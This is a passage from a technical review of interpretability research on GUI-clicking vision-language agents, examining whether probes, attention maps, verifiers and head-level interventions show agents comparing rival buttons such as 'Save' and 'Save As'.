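Neo and colleagues trained probes at two tokens, the marker that opens the coordinate field and the bracket before the first digit. Around layer 14 of 28, the probes recovered the square's true position with an average error below 10 pixels, accurate enough to identify the right patch. Probes trained to predict where the model would click were off by 16 to 20 pixels. A third kind of probe predicted whether the click would land one patch too low, and its balanced accuracy reached 80% in the late layers, compared with 50% for guessing.

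For activation patching, the researchers used a single pair of images, with a blue square at (154, 154) in one and at (238, 238) in the other. They copied vectors between the runs and measured whether this made the model favour 1 or 2 as its next digit. The effect was strong at the marker in layers 21 to 25 and at the bracket in the last two layers. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model computes a position at the marker and retrieves it when it writes the digits. They locate the failure in the late layers, where an accurate position may become biased.

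The patching result supports that last step less than it appears to. The first digit belongs to x, but the model's typical error is in y. The experiment shows where the model holds information about horizontal position in one pair of images, and the vertical error could arise elsewhere. Copying vectors between runs that differ in the first digit of y, with the same x already written, would test the vertical position.

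### Two positions for one element

Neo and colleagues conclude that the model represents the correct and incorrect locations at the same time. The probe for the model's own clicks is not strong evidence of this, because most of the clicks are a fixed distance below the square, and a linear probe can add a fixed distance to any position it reads. Suppose a probe read the true position perfectly and always added 28 pixels to y. It would match the model's row on the 837 clicks with the most common error, and be one patch off on the 413 correct clicks and the 76 that landed two patches low. Its average vertical error over those 1,326 images would be about 10 pixels, even if the model's vector contained no second location.

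The 80% probe is better evidence, because adding a constant can't predict which clicks will go wrong. But if errors were more common in some rows than in others, a probe could predict many of them from the true position. The study does establish that the right position can be readable midway through a pass that ends in a wrong click, and that the late layers contain some sign of the coming error. To that extent, a right and a wrong location can coexist inside the model.

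But the image contained no rival to the square. The patch below it was plain grey and did not fit the instruction, so any competition was between two positions for the same element. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from real interfaces that the clickable part tends to lie below the most conspicuous feature. *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* (2025) identifies other sources of wrong coordinates, including faulty position signals and a tendency to default to certain digits. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that models lose considerable accuracy when they have to answer with a coordinate, but little or none when the question gives them one. None of these explanations requires the model to consider a second button.

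On a real screen, the same fault could look like a wrong choice. If a menu had rows 28 pixels high and "Save As" directly beneath "Save", a model that had settled on "Save" but clicked one patch too low would open "Save As", and anyone counting clicks would record a preference for the wrong button. Placing the two buttons side by side would distinguish a misplaced click from a wrong choice, because a click that was too low would miss both.

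The same tools could test whether a model considers two buttons if the image contained both. A researcher could train one probe to predict the position of "Save" from the last prompt token at every layer, and another to do the same for "Save As". If both probes worked in the middle layers but only the one for the chosen button worked later, the model would have represented two candidates and dropped one. To find out whether the dropped candidate affected the choice, the researcher would have to change its vector in the middle layers and see whether the click became more or less likely.

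### Predicting an agent's choice before it writes

The closest evidence on a working agent's decisions comes from an agent that reads text instead of screenshots. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B a list of the actions available on live web pages. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, the model wrote an action that wasn't on the list, typically one aimed at a search box that the page didn't have. A linear probe at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, predicted these invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80.

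The direction that this kind of probe reads also affects what the agent does. By shifting the model's internal state along a direction the probe had learned, Aghzal and colleagues corrected up to 85% of the invented actions, but 7% of the valid ones went wrong. They made this change after the end of the prompt, at the token where the model begins to specify the element. The probe's predictions were also more accurate by then, which suggests that at the end of the prompt the model has more of a leaning than a finished decision. The probe predicts only whether the agent will invent an element, not which real element it will pick or whether it compared them.

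Part of what the probe learned was specific to the prompt's format. When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, both the prediction and the correction became much less effective. A probe trained on one style of interface could fail on another for the same reason, even if the agent chose buttons the same way.

Activation patching was harder still, because two steps of a real task rarely differ in just one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs by removing the action the agent had chosen, but the agent then invented one in only 38% of cases. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier in the task. Corrupting the list in those steps often didn't change its choice, because it could copy the element from its history. A GUI agent that has clicked "Save As" before could do the same, and its attention to the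 current screenshot would then reveal little about why it chose that button.

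## Attention trained to point at the target

The models in the earlier experiments wrote coordinates, and attention was only part of how they produced them. GUI-Actor instead clicks where its attention map is brightest. When training succeeds, the map therefore has one bright element, whether or not the model compared that element with others.

### How GUI-Actor points

*GUI-Actor* replaces the digits in the click command with a special token called ACTOR. It turns that token into a click in five steps:

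1. The language model processes the screenshot and the instruction, then writes the command. The method takes the final layer's vector at the ACTOR token.
2. An added attention layer mixes the vision encoder's patch vectors, so that patches of the same button can end up with similar vectors.
3. Two small networks convert the ACTOR vector and the patch vectors to a common format, giving z for the token and zᵢ for patch i.
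4. Each patch gets the score αᵢ = z·zᵢ / √d, and a softmax over all patches turns the scores into attention weights aᵢ.
5. The system clicks on the patch with the highest weight.

For training, GUI-Actor's developers mark the K patches that overlap the target's box. Each of these has a desired weight pᵢ of 1/K, and every other patch has 0. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual weights are from the desired ones:

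L = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / aᵢ)

Suppose "Save As" covers four patches. The loss is zero if each has an attention weight of 0.25. If the four patches instead share 70% of the weight equally, each has 0.175 and the loss is 0.36, whether the other 30% falls on "Save" or on a blank margin.

The ACTOR vector comes from the last layer, so the language model may already have chosen "Save As" by the time it produces the vector. If so, z may represent that button, and the map only locates it. Alternatively, z may represent the user's request, and the choice between the buttons may happen when the patches are scored. Both could produce the same map.

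In one experiment, the developers froze the language model and trained only the new parts, about 103 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on ScreenSpot was 73.5%, compared with 88.3% when they trained the whole model. The language model therefore already held much of the information needed for pointing without being trained to point, but the experiment doesn't show whether that information was a request or a finished choice.

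### What several bright regions mean

When GUI-Actor's map has several bright regions, they are actual alternatives for the click, because the system scores all patches against the same z in one pass and clicks where the score is highest. If "Save As" scores 2 and "Save" scores 1, the system clicks "Save As", but raising the score for "Save" above 2 would change the click.

Taking the highest score meets the definition of deliberation only weakly. It is a comparison, and it affects the click, but the score for "Save As" may be the same whether or not "Save" is on the screen. If so, the model rates each button independently. Alternatively, the two buttons could influence each other's scores earlier, in the language model or in the layer that mixes the patches.

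The developers measured the value of the lower-ranked regions with Hit@k, the share of cases in which at least one of the top k predictions is correct. GUI-Actor improved substantially from Hit@1 to Hit@3, so the right element was often second or third in its ranking. Versions of Aguvis, a model that writes coordinates, improved only slightly. Their three randomly sampled answers were mostly the same point with tiny shifts, such as (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666).

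This contrast comes partly from the method. GUI-Actor's regions can't overlap, so its three guesses are always in different places, while Aguvis's can all land on one button. Aguvis's near-identical answers still suggest that it gave other buttons little probability when it wrote the position. It may have considered them earlier and dropped them, or never considered them.

The other bright regions are sometimes equally good targets. In one of GUI-Actor's examples, the instruction is "check shopping cart", and the attention map highlights both an icon in the corner and a text link in the middle of the page. Both are clickable, but the benchmark accepts only the icon.

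Several bright regions can also appear when elements aren't competing. Chen and colleagues, whose method V2P builds on GUI-Actor, asked their model to locate the "1", "0" and "00" keys of a calculator at the same time. The map highlighted all three, with "1" brightest. They attribute the order of brightness to the keys' natural priority, but the model was asked to find all three, so it had no reason to choose between them.

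Their failure cases include the opposite pattern, a strong peak on an icon that resembles the target but has a different purpose. They also show attention scattered over cluttered screens, which they interpret as low confidence. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either pattern occurs.

### Checking the candidates one at a time

GUI-Actor also includes a separately trained model, the verifier, which checks the candidates from the map. It receives the instruction and an image with a red circle around one position, and it answers "True" or "False". Its score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of both answers.

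The system considers up to 20 patches with the highest attention and drops any with less than a fifth of the strongest patch's weight. It also adds points between neighbouring patches, since a small icon can straddle two of them. The verifier then checks candidates in order of attention, and the system accepts the first whose score exceeds a threshold (0.95 on ScreenSpot-Pro, 0.8 on the easier benchmarks). If no score does, it takes the candidate with the highest one.

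Suppose "Save" has the most attention and a verifier score of 0.96, while "Save As" would score 0.99. With a threshold of 0.95, the system clicks "Save" and never checks "Save As". If "Save" scores 0.90 instead, the system moves on and accepts "Save As". It compares the two scores with each other only when every candidate falls short of the threshold. Otherwise, it checks candidates in order of attention and accepts the first one that meets the threshold.

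The verifier might still compare buttons internally. It receives a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel crop around the circle, so when the circle is on "Save", it can also process a neighbouring "Save As" button and answer "False" because that button fits better. A better match on the far side of a large monitor would be outside the crop. The training data somewhat encourages the verifier to learn such distinctions, because some negative examples place the circle on another element of the same screenshot.

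The verifier raised GUI-Actor-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 40.7% to 44.2%, and from 22.9% to 35.8% for the version with the frozen language model. So on at least 12.9% of the tasks, the frozen version's candidates included a correct position that wasn't its first choice. Some of these corrections may have moved the click from the edge of an icon to its centre rather than from one element to another.

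*Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidates from the agent's outputs instead of an attention map. At each step, the agent produces its default action and eight random samples. Bel merges duplicates, draws each click as a red circle on a separate copy of the screenshot, and passes typing, scrolling and other actions as text. A decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each possible answer, then estimates how likely each action is to be correct.

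Jev also judges each action alone, but Bel scores every candidate before it decides. If p₀ is the default action's probability and p* is the highest probability among all the candidates, Bel switches when

p₀ < τ and p* − p₀ ≥ m

For the agent GUI-R1-3B, τ is 0.8 and m is 0. If the default is "Save" with a score of 0.70 and "Save As" scores 0.90, Bel switches to "Save As". If "Save" scores 0.85, Bel keeps it even if "Save As" scores 0.99. Bel therefore compares candidates more fully than GUI-Actor's verifier, but it too can keep an acceptable first choice over a better alternative.

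Bel raised GUI-R1-3B's average success on six sets of recorded steps from 60.7% to 65.4%. That measure counts a click as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen from the recorded point, so clicking "Save As" instead of a neighbouring "Save" would often count as correct. ScreenSpot-Pro gives better evidence because it requires a click on the right element, and accuracy there rose from 28.5% to 33.7%.

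Fan and colleagues also used GUI-Actor's verifier to choose among sampled actions on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. It lowered GUI-R1-3B's success from 38.0% to 35.9%, while Bel raised it to 50.8%. They point out that the verifier judges only where a click lands. It also learned from descriptions of elements, which prepare it poorly to decide which step serves a larger goal. In one of Bel's examples, a travel app still has Beijing as the destination when the user wants Rome. Bel taps the destination field, while the other methods tap "Search". A verifier that only checks whether the click lands on a search button could easily approve the wrong step.

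Both systems compare candidates outside the agent, where a researcher can log each one and its score. This comparison is not evidence that the agent weighed the same candidates in its own attention.

### Three ways of shaping the map

Later methods changed how training shapes the attention map. *GUI-AIMA*, which trains the language model's own attention heads, places a token called ANCHOR after the screenshot and the instruction, then combines that token's attention maps from all heads and layers. A head's map gets more weight if the instruction word most closely related to the image attends strongly to the screenshot in that head. Training teaches the combined map to favour patches near the target's centre and give no weight to patches outside the target.

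GUI-AIMA trains only the ANCHOR token's attention to match the desired map. Its developers left out the instruction tokens because they expected including them to harm the model's general abilities. The instruction tokens could therefore attend to both "Save" and "Save As" while the ANCHOR map shows only one of them. A researcher who wants to find out whether the model compares buttons would do better to start with the instruction tokens.

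V2P adds a penalty for attention outside the target. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier losses reward attention on the target without penalising the background. That isn't quite right, because the weights sum to 1 and any weight on the background already increases GUI-Actor's loss. What V2P changes is which patches matter most. Its penalty is

aₖ Σ aᵢ²

where aₖ is the weight on a target patch and the sum covers the patches outside the target. If a single patch of "Save" has 30% of the weight, the sum is 0.09. If 30 background patches have 1% each, it is 0.003. The penalty is therefore 30 times as large for the concentrated peak, which is also the pattern that looks most like a rival.

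V2P trains attention to match a bell-shaped map centred on the target. The paper attributes its best results to a sharp peak, but its printed formula sets the map's standard deviations to the target's full width and height. Only about 15% of the map's total then falls inside the target, and about 9% falls on a button of the same size directly beside it. If the code follows this formula, then when the target is "Save As", some of the attention on a neighbouring "Save" button comes from the training labels rather than from the model weighing both buttons. V2P's penalty tends to reduce this attention.

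Kim, Chen and colleagues, in *Look Where You're Told*, propose Attention Cycle-Consistency, which can be added to GUI-Actor or GUI-AIMA. During training, a small language model reconstructs the instruction from the attended patches, and the reconstruction must produce the same attention map as the original instruction. A third loss pulls the map's entropy towards 0.5 nats. For two patches, that corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20, so the loss would penalise an even split between "Save" and "Save As" even if the instruction fitted both equally well.

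| Method | Starting point | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-AIMA, 3B | GUI-Actor, trained on the same 45,000 examples | 36.0% → 43.4% |
| V2P, 7B | GUI-Actor | 44.6% → 52.5% |
| Attention Cycle-Consistency, 3B | GUI-Actor with a zoom step | 48.0% → 51.0% |
| Attention Cycle-Consistency, 3B | GUI-AIMA with a zoom step | 55.2% → 57.1% |

We can't rank the methods by these gains because their starting points and training data differ. When PixelOne's developers tested released models under a common setup, GUI-AIMA-3B scored 53.9% in a single pass and V2P-7B scored 52.3%.

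Reducing the spread of attention explains only part of the gains. V2P's score fell from 52.5% to 47.5% without its hill-shaped labels, and to 44.3% without the penalty as well. Removing the entropy loss from Attention Cycle-Consistency lowered accuracy by only 0.38 points, or about six tasks. GUI-AIMA's largest single improvement over GUI-Actor came from reading the model's own attention through the ANCHOR token, which gave 40.2% even with all heads weighted equally.

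Many errors also have little to do with competing elements far from the target. In one test, GUI-AIMA was 47.1% accurate, and 306 of its roughly 837 misses fell within five patches of the target. A second pass on an enlarged crop corrected 215 clicks and made 33 correct ones wrong. Some of the near misses may have landed on neighbouring buttons, but the developers attribute them mainly to small errors in position.

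### Why a sharper map may hide a rival

Training can make a rival element nearly disappear from the attention map without changing the agent's choice. The earlier scores of 2 for "Save As", 1 for "Save" and 0 for the margin give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training triples every score, the weights become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The entropy drops from 0.83 to 0.21 nats, but the order stays the same, and any change to the screen that would have put "Save" ahead before training still would.

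Sharpening could make a complete system worse at considering alternatives. GUI-Actor's verifier only checks patches with at least a fifth of the strongest patch's weight. With the original scores, "Save" has 37% of the weight of "Save As", so the verifier checks it. Tripling the scores reduces this to 5%, so the verifier skips "Save" and can no longer correct a mistaken first choice.

Real training does more than multiply the scores. Chen and colleagues examined 182 tasks that V2P got right and GUI-Actor got wrong, and attributed 92 of the corrections to less distraction from the background. In those cases, the ranking must have changed. A model can rank the right element first because it ignores its rivals or because it compares them more accurately, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

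The maps are also less concentrated than they appear in these papers' examples. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Kim and colleagues found that the share of attention inside the target averaged 12.8% in their baseline and 17.3% with their method. The entropy fell from 4.22 to 3.46 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 68 patches to one over about 32. The training goal was 0.5 nats, equivalent to fewer than two patches. Even in models trained to point, more than four fifths of the attention fell outside the target. The click can still be right because it depends on the strongest patch, not the total. Kim and colleagues don't report how much of the remaining attention was on plausible rivals.

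### From listed options to patches

*PixelOne* connects attention over patches to an explicit choice between options. It starts with VideoJEV, a model that answers questions by scoring a list of text options, and first trains a teacher to find targets by choosing from lists of rows and columns. The teacher divides the screen into a 4 × 4 grid, multiplies the row and column probabilities for each cell, and keeps the best two cells. It then enlarges those cells and repeats the search twice with 8 × 8 grids.

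The student starts with the teacher's parameters, including the part that scores options. This part compares a query vector with the vector at the end of each text option in the teacher, and with each visual token in the student. The student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gave to different regions during its search.

Starting the student from the teacher's parameters raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 8.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter student and 2.7 points for the 35-billion-parameter one. Learning from the teacher's probabilities added another 4.2 and 0.8 points. The same scoring mechanism can therefore serve for listed options and for patches. But the teacher had also been trained to find GUI targets, which may account for part of the gain from its parameters. Starting a student from a model with the same amount of GUI training but no option lists would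 separate the effect of that training from that of the option lists.

In a related comparison on ScreenSpot-Pro, the large student scored 56.3% when it learned from the teacher's probabilities and 53.6% when it learned only from the teacher's final click. The probabilities mostly taught it to click more precisely, and there is little sign that learning about alternatives made it better at choosing between buttons. Compared with a student trained without the probabilities, it selected a correct patch for 1,075 targets instead of 1,070, while errors in choosing a pixel within a correct patch fell from 251 to 185.

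Patches also don't correspond one to one with the elements the model could choose. A wide "Save As" button may cover ten patches, giving the model ten options for one element. Two small icons may share a patch, so the model treats them as one option, and the part that picks the pixel has to choose between them. PixelOne's training partly allows for wide buttons by rewarding the total probability on all patches that contain part of the target. To compare "Save" with "Save As", a researcher would likewise have to add up the probability on each button's patches.

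## Whether the attended regions cause the answer

GUI-Actor is built so that the patch with the most attention determines the click. In a model that writes coordinates, however, a strongly attended button may have no effect on the click, because the model may not use the information it gathers there. Researchers can test this by changing the attention weights, hiding the attended region or switching off particular heads. Apart from the experiment that strengthened attention to strongly attended regions of a screenshot, nearly all such tests use text, photographs or comic strips. None of the experiments below involves clicking on an interface, so they apply to GUI agents only by analogy.

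### Two maps, one prediction

The dispute began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) replaced the attention weights in trained models and left everything else unchanged. They first shuffled the weights at random. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within a small margin, and they often found very different ones. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical attention maps and 0.69 nats for maps that don't overlap. A map with all its weight on "Save" and another with all its weight on "Save As" would be 0.69 nats apart. If the agent clicked "Save As" with either map, neither map would explain the click.

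Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treated attention weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. In a real model, the weights can't be chosen separately for each example, because the same parameters have to work for every input. They therefore trained a second model, an adversary, to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the adversarial attention performed less reliably than the learned attention, so the earlier paper had not ruled out attention as an explanation. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) questioned this test because an adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes will probably learn similar patterns, and therefore similar attention.

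Neither side showed that a particular attention map explains a particular output. Images give another reason to expect that different attention maps can produce the same output, because many visual tokens hold information about the same object.

### Sharp maps and wrong answers

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that a model with sharply focused attention is more likely to be right. The study gave three vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, 3,090 questions about images. Most of the questions asked whether an object was present, how many there were or how they were arranged. A companion paper, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), describes the measures. The researchers averaged each layer's attention over all heads and answer tokens and computed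 its entropy. They also kept the patches that made up the top 30% of the attention, joined neighbouring ones and counted the regions beyond the first.

The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of extra regions and −0.012 for the entropy, and neither differs significantly from zero. If the extra bright regions were alternatives the model was weighing, they should be more common in hard choices, which should also produce more errors. The result therefore counts against treating the number of bright regions as the number of options the model is weighing. It is weaker evidence about a toolbar, because answering a question such as "Is there a dog?" doesn't require choosing between objects.

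Attention was somewhat informative about correctness. In PaliGemma, the best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.28). A classifier trained on attention from 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for one trained on the model's internal vectors.

The attended regions also mattered for the answers. When the researchers hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary even though its shape poorly predicts whether the answer is right. But hiding almost a third of an image could lower accuracy whichever patches are hidden, so the test needs a comparison with hiding random patches. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) makes this comparison for a model with a dedicated component for finding visual evidence. On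 V* Bench, a set of visual questions, hiding the regions this component attended to cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%.

A model can also attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families on questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence in the image. The models' deeper layers attended more to patches showing the evidence than to other patches, even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it, partly because associations learned from text override it.

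However, a model could also attend to the right label and misread it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the model attends to the right region but gives it a wrong attribute in its text. Liu and colleagues also highlighted the attended regions in the image and asked the question again, which improved accuracy in all four families. The regions must therefore often have held information that the model hadn't used properly, but the highlighting may have helped the model read the regions as well as rely on them.

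This mismatch may be less common in clicking, because a model has to output the coordinates of the wrong place to click wrongly, whereas it can answer a question about a photograph wrongly even when its answer depends on the right region. In the GUI models that Lin and colleagues studied, attention during decoding was further from the target when the click was wrong.

### Heads that follow the description

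Studies of individual heads give stronger evidence of cause than averaged maps do. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to whatever the model is describing. They showed it comic strips with six panels in a row and asked what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on. For each head, they measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to the panel in question:

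GazeScore = (1/6) Σ Aₖₖ

where Aₖₖ is the attention weight on panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. They call the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. These make up 8.7% of the model's 1,152 heads and are mostly in layers 20 to 28.

Gandikota and Bau then forced these heads to attend to a panel they chose. They added a very large number to the attention scores of that panel's patches and subtracted the same number from the scores of the other panels' patches. They asked the model a question about the whole strip, and another model judged which panel the answer described.

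| Heads redirected | Answers describing the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| Random other heads | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |
| Chance | 16.7% |

Redirecting every head produced nonsense. Redirecting only the gaze heads also worked on photographs. When the researchers pointed these heads at one object and asked what was there, the model named the object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads. For the smallest objects, about the size of a toolbar icon, the figure was 61.7%. The method worked on Qwen models of several sizes and on two other model families, but poorly or not at all on the LLaVA models and Bunny-3B, whose vision encoders were frozen during training.

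These heads seem more likely to retrieve the content of a panel already chosen than to compare panels. In the test that identified them, the question specified the panel, so the model didn't have to choose one. When the model described the strip panel by panel, the heads' attention jumped to the next panel within a few tokens of the description moving on.

The steering result doesn't change this, even though it shows that the heads affect the output. In one run, the researchers switched the target panel every 50 tokens. The model kept numbering its descriptions in order but described whichever panel the heads were attending to. The heads therefore supply the content, while something else normally determines where they attend. If a GUI agent has similar heads, forcing their attention from "Save As" to "Save" might well move the click to "Save". That move wouldn't show that the agent had considered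 "Save" before the researcher intervened. Other heads, possibly in earlier layers, could still have compared the two buttons.

### Heads needed to place a box

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, cited earlier for comparing all heads with a selected twenty, also tests what happens without those twenty. The task is closer to clicking, because the model receives a description of an object in a photograph and writes the coordinates of a box around it. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* uses 200 examples to rank heads by how much attention the output tokens give to the correct object, then sets the output of the top 20 heads to zero. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half their combined area.

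| Model | All heads active | Without 20 random heads | Without 20 visual retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 86.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.1% |

Seven further models showed the same contrast. The models still wrote boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong places, so the loss was not a general failure to produce output. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the 20 heads are all in layers 17 to 23, close to the layers where the target stood out most clearly in the screenshots given to the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B.

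These heads are clearly important for locating an object, but the test doesn't distinguish choosing the object from looking up its position. Under either account, a model that can't retrieve the position will misplace the box. The locations of the misplaced boxes would help distinguish the two. Boxes around a similar object would suggest that the model could no longer tell the candidates apart, while boxes around nothing in particular would suggest that it had lost only the position. Setting a head's output to zero also removes whatever the head gathered from the text, so the damage may not come entirely from lost attention to the image.

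### Which heads matter depends on where attention is read

Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads come from different tests, and each study used few random heads as controls. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-VL-8B. They varied the wording of the question, the type of image and the tokens whose attention they measured. They then compared each of the 12 resulting sets of 100 heads with at least 20 random sets from the same layers.

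Reading attention from different tokens, with the same images and questions, left a median of only 49 of the 100 selected heads unchanged, whereas two random halves of the same data gave sets that shared 96 to 99. The gaze and retrieval methods had only two of their top 20 heads in common. A finding about "the heads that attend to the target" may therefore apply to only one of several groups of heads.

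The groups also differed in whether the model needed them. Kadir and Sonntag blocked each group of heads from attending to the image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about photographs. Normally, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.995. One group had been selected by attention from the question's own tokens, using prompts such as "Find the truck". Blocking it lowered the probability to about 0.88, a larger drop than blocking any of 250 random groups produced. Blocking the heads selected by attention from the prompt's last token left the probability at about 0.99.

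So GUI maps read from the last token of the prompt, such as those that Lin and colleagues made for this same model, may be misleading. Heads can attend to the right object from that token even though the answer doesn't depend on their doing so. Kadir and Sonntag also found that blocking the image only at the question and answer-option tokens had the full effect, while blocking it only at the last token had none. This fits the transfer that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues traced from the question's tokens to the last one. If the same holds for clicks, a comparison of "Save" and "Save As" is more likely to show up at the instruction's words than at the end of the prompt.

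But the test required only a single-letter answer. An agent writing several coordinate digits can attend to the screenshot at each digit, which may be why the retrieval study found its most important heads by measuring attention from the output tokens. The result also varies between models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the heads selected from the last token mattered about as much as the others.

The steering results are less clear. Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a grid, pointed each set of heads at the correct photograph and then at another, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer. At the strength used for gaze heads, none of the 12 sets outperformed its random controls. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so the result of a comparison with one random set, like the one in *Gaze Heads*, depends heavily on which set is drawn. The 83.1% result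 is still evidence that redirecting those 100 heads changes the description, but the audit casts doubt on whether they do this better than randomly chosen heads.

The strength of the intervention may be the reason. Adding 10,000 to some attention scores and subtracting it from others removes all attention to the rest of the image. In a small trial that used 3 instead, a patch in the chosen region got about 400 times the weight of an otherwise equal patch outside it. At that strength, the gaze heads found on comics scored 0.31, compared with an average of −0.13 for random sets. Two sets selected from the question's tokens scored 0.87 and 0.79. These results are preliminary because there were only five random sets for each, but they suggest that a weaker intervention is better for finding out what particular heads do.

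Another of the audit's tests could be adapted to look for deliberation. The test hides one photograph in the grid from a set of heads, either the correct photograph or another, and compares the effects. In the audit, the wrong answers named things that weren't in the grid, so the other photographs were never candidates. If the grid held buttons instead, a researcher could hide only "Save" from the heads and measure the probability of clicking "Save As". A change would be much better evidence of comparison than the damage from hiding "Save As", because the agent has to locate that button whether or not it considers others.

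### Building a map from answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) avoids attention weights altogether and builds a map from the model's answers about parts of the image. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows the model each band alone. For each one, it asks whether the thing in question is there and records the probability of "yes". The value of the cell where row i meets column j is the product of the two probabilities:

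Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) × pⱼ(column)

This takes 16 runs of the model and no access to its internals, so it also works on commercial models that return token probabilities.

In the first test, Qwen3-VL-4B pointed at objects described in words. AnswerMap gave the cell the model pointed to a higher value than a random cell 82% of the time. An attention map from the model's best layer did so 38% of the time, worse than chance, which the paper attributes to attention sinks. The second test hid the brightest eighth of each map and counted how many correct answers changed. It used questions from TextVQA (about text in photographs) and GQA (about objects and their relations).

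| What chose the hidden region | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time to see which matters | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention in the best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Chance | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On GQA, hiding the most attended region changed fewer answers than hiding a random one. This is strong evidence against treating an ordinary attention map as an explanation, at least for these photographs. But none of the attention maps tested came from selected heads, so the result doesn't conflict with the evidence for retrieval heads. Attention also did better at pointing in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, where it scored 63% compared with AnswerMap's 82%.

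When two buttons are rivals, AnswerMap can score empty parts of the screen as highly as the buttons themselves. Suppose "Save" is near the top left of the screen and "Save As" near the bottom right, and every row or column band containing either button gets a probability of 0.9. Both buttons then score 0.81, but so do the two empty places where the row of one crosses the column of the other. Buttons side by side in a toolbar avoid this problem because they share a row.

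Even then, two bright buttons wouldn't show that the model had compared them. The vertical band through "Save" doesn't contain "Save As", so the band's score can't depend on "Save As". The map could show that the model treats each button as a candidate when the other is absent, but not whether either one affects the click when both are on the screen.

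## What changes when a rival button is added, altered or removed

A counterfactual edit can test whether "Save" affects the click when both buttons are on the screen. The researcher changes one thing in the screenshot, such as the colour of "Save", and checks whether the agent's click or attention changes.

### What each edit should do

Suppose again that the user wants to keep the old version of a file and the agent clicks "Save As". The researcher reads the model's attention at a point where it might not have chosen yet, such as the instruction's tokens in a middle layer. Attention there should have two peaks if the model is still weighing "Save As" against a rival button, but only one if it has already chosen.

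The two accounts predict similar clicks because the model processes an edited screenshot from the beginning, so even a model that chooses early can choose differently.

| Edit | Click, under either account | Attention if the model is deliberating | Attention if it has already chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "Save" | Stays on "Save As" | Two peaks become one | One peak on "Save As", before and after |
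| Duplicate "Save As" | Lands on one of the copies | Covers both copies and "Save" | One peak, on the copy the model clicks |
| Swap the labels or positions | Follows the words "Save As" | Two peaks remain, and the stronger one moves | The single peak moves |
| Make "Save" larger or more colourful | May move to "Save", mainly in close choices | Shifts gradually towards "Save", even while the click stays the same | Stays on "Save As" until the click changes, then jumps |

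To tell from the click alone whether the agent is weighing several elements or attending only to the one it has chosen, the researcher would have to change "Save" partway through the computation, when the change could no longer affect a choice already made.

Deleting the agent's second-choice button is the least useful way to test how it chooses what to click, because the agent would still click its first choice under almost any method of choosing. Changing a rival button's size or colour is more useful because researchers can do so in small steps and see whether attention shifts gradually or all at once.

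Duplicates need their own scoring rule, because most benchmarks accept only one location. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) audits 11 models' clicks that ScreenSpot-V2 counts as wrong. It finds that 6.4% of these clicks, and 14.4% of those on web pages, would have had the same effect as a correct click.

If the buttons swap places and the model still clicks where "Save As" used to be, that suggests it relied on position. In *GUI-Perturbed*, some clicks landed where the target had been before the researchers shrank the page to 70%. If "Save As" has its own icon, swapping only the labels shows whether the model followed the text or the icon.

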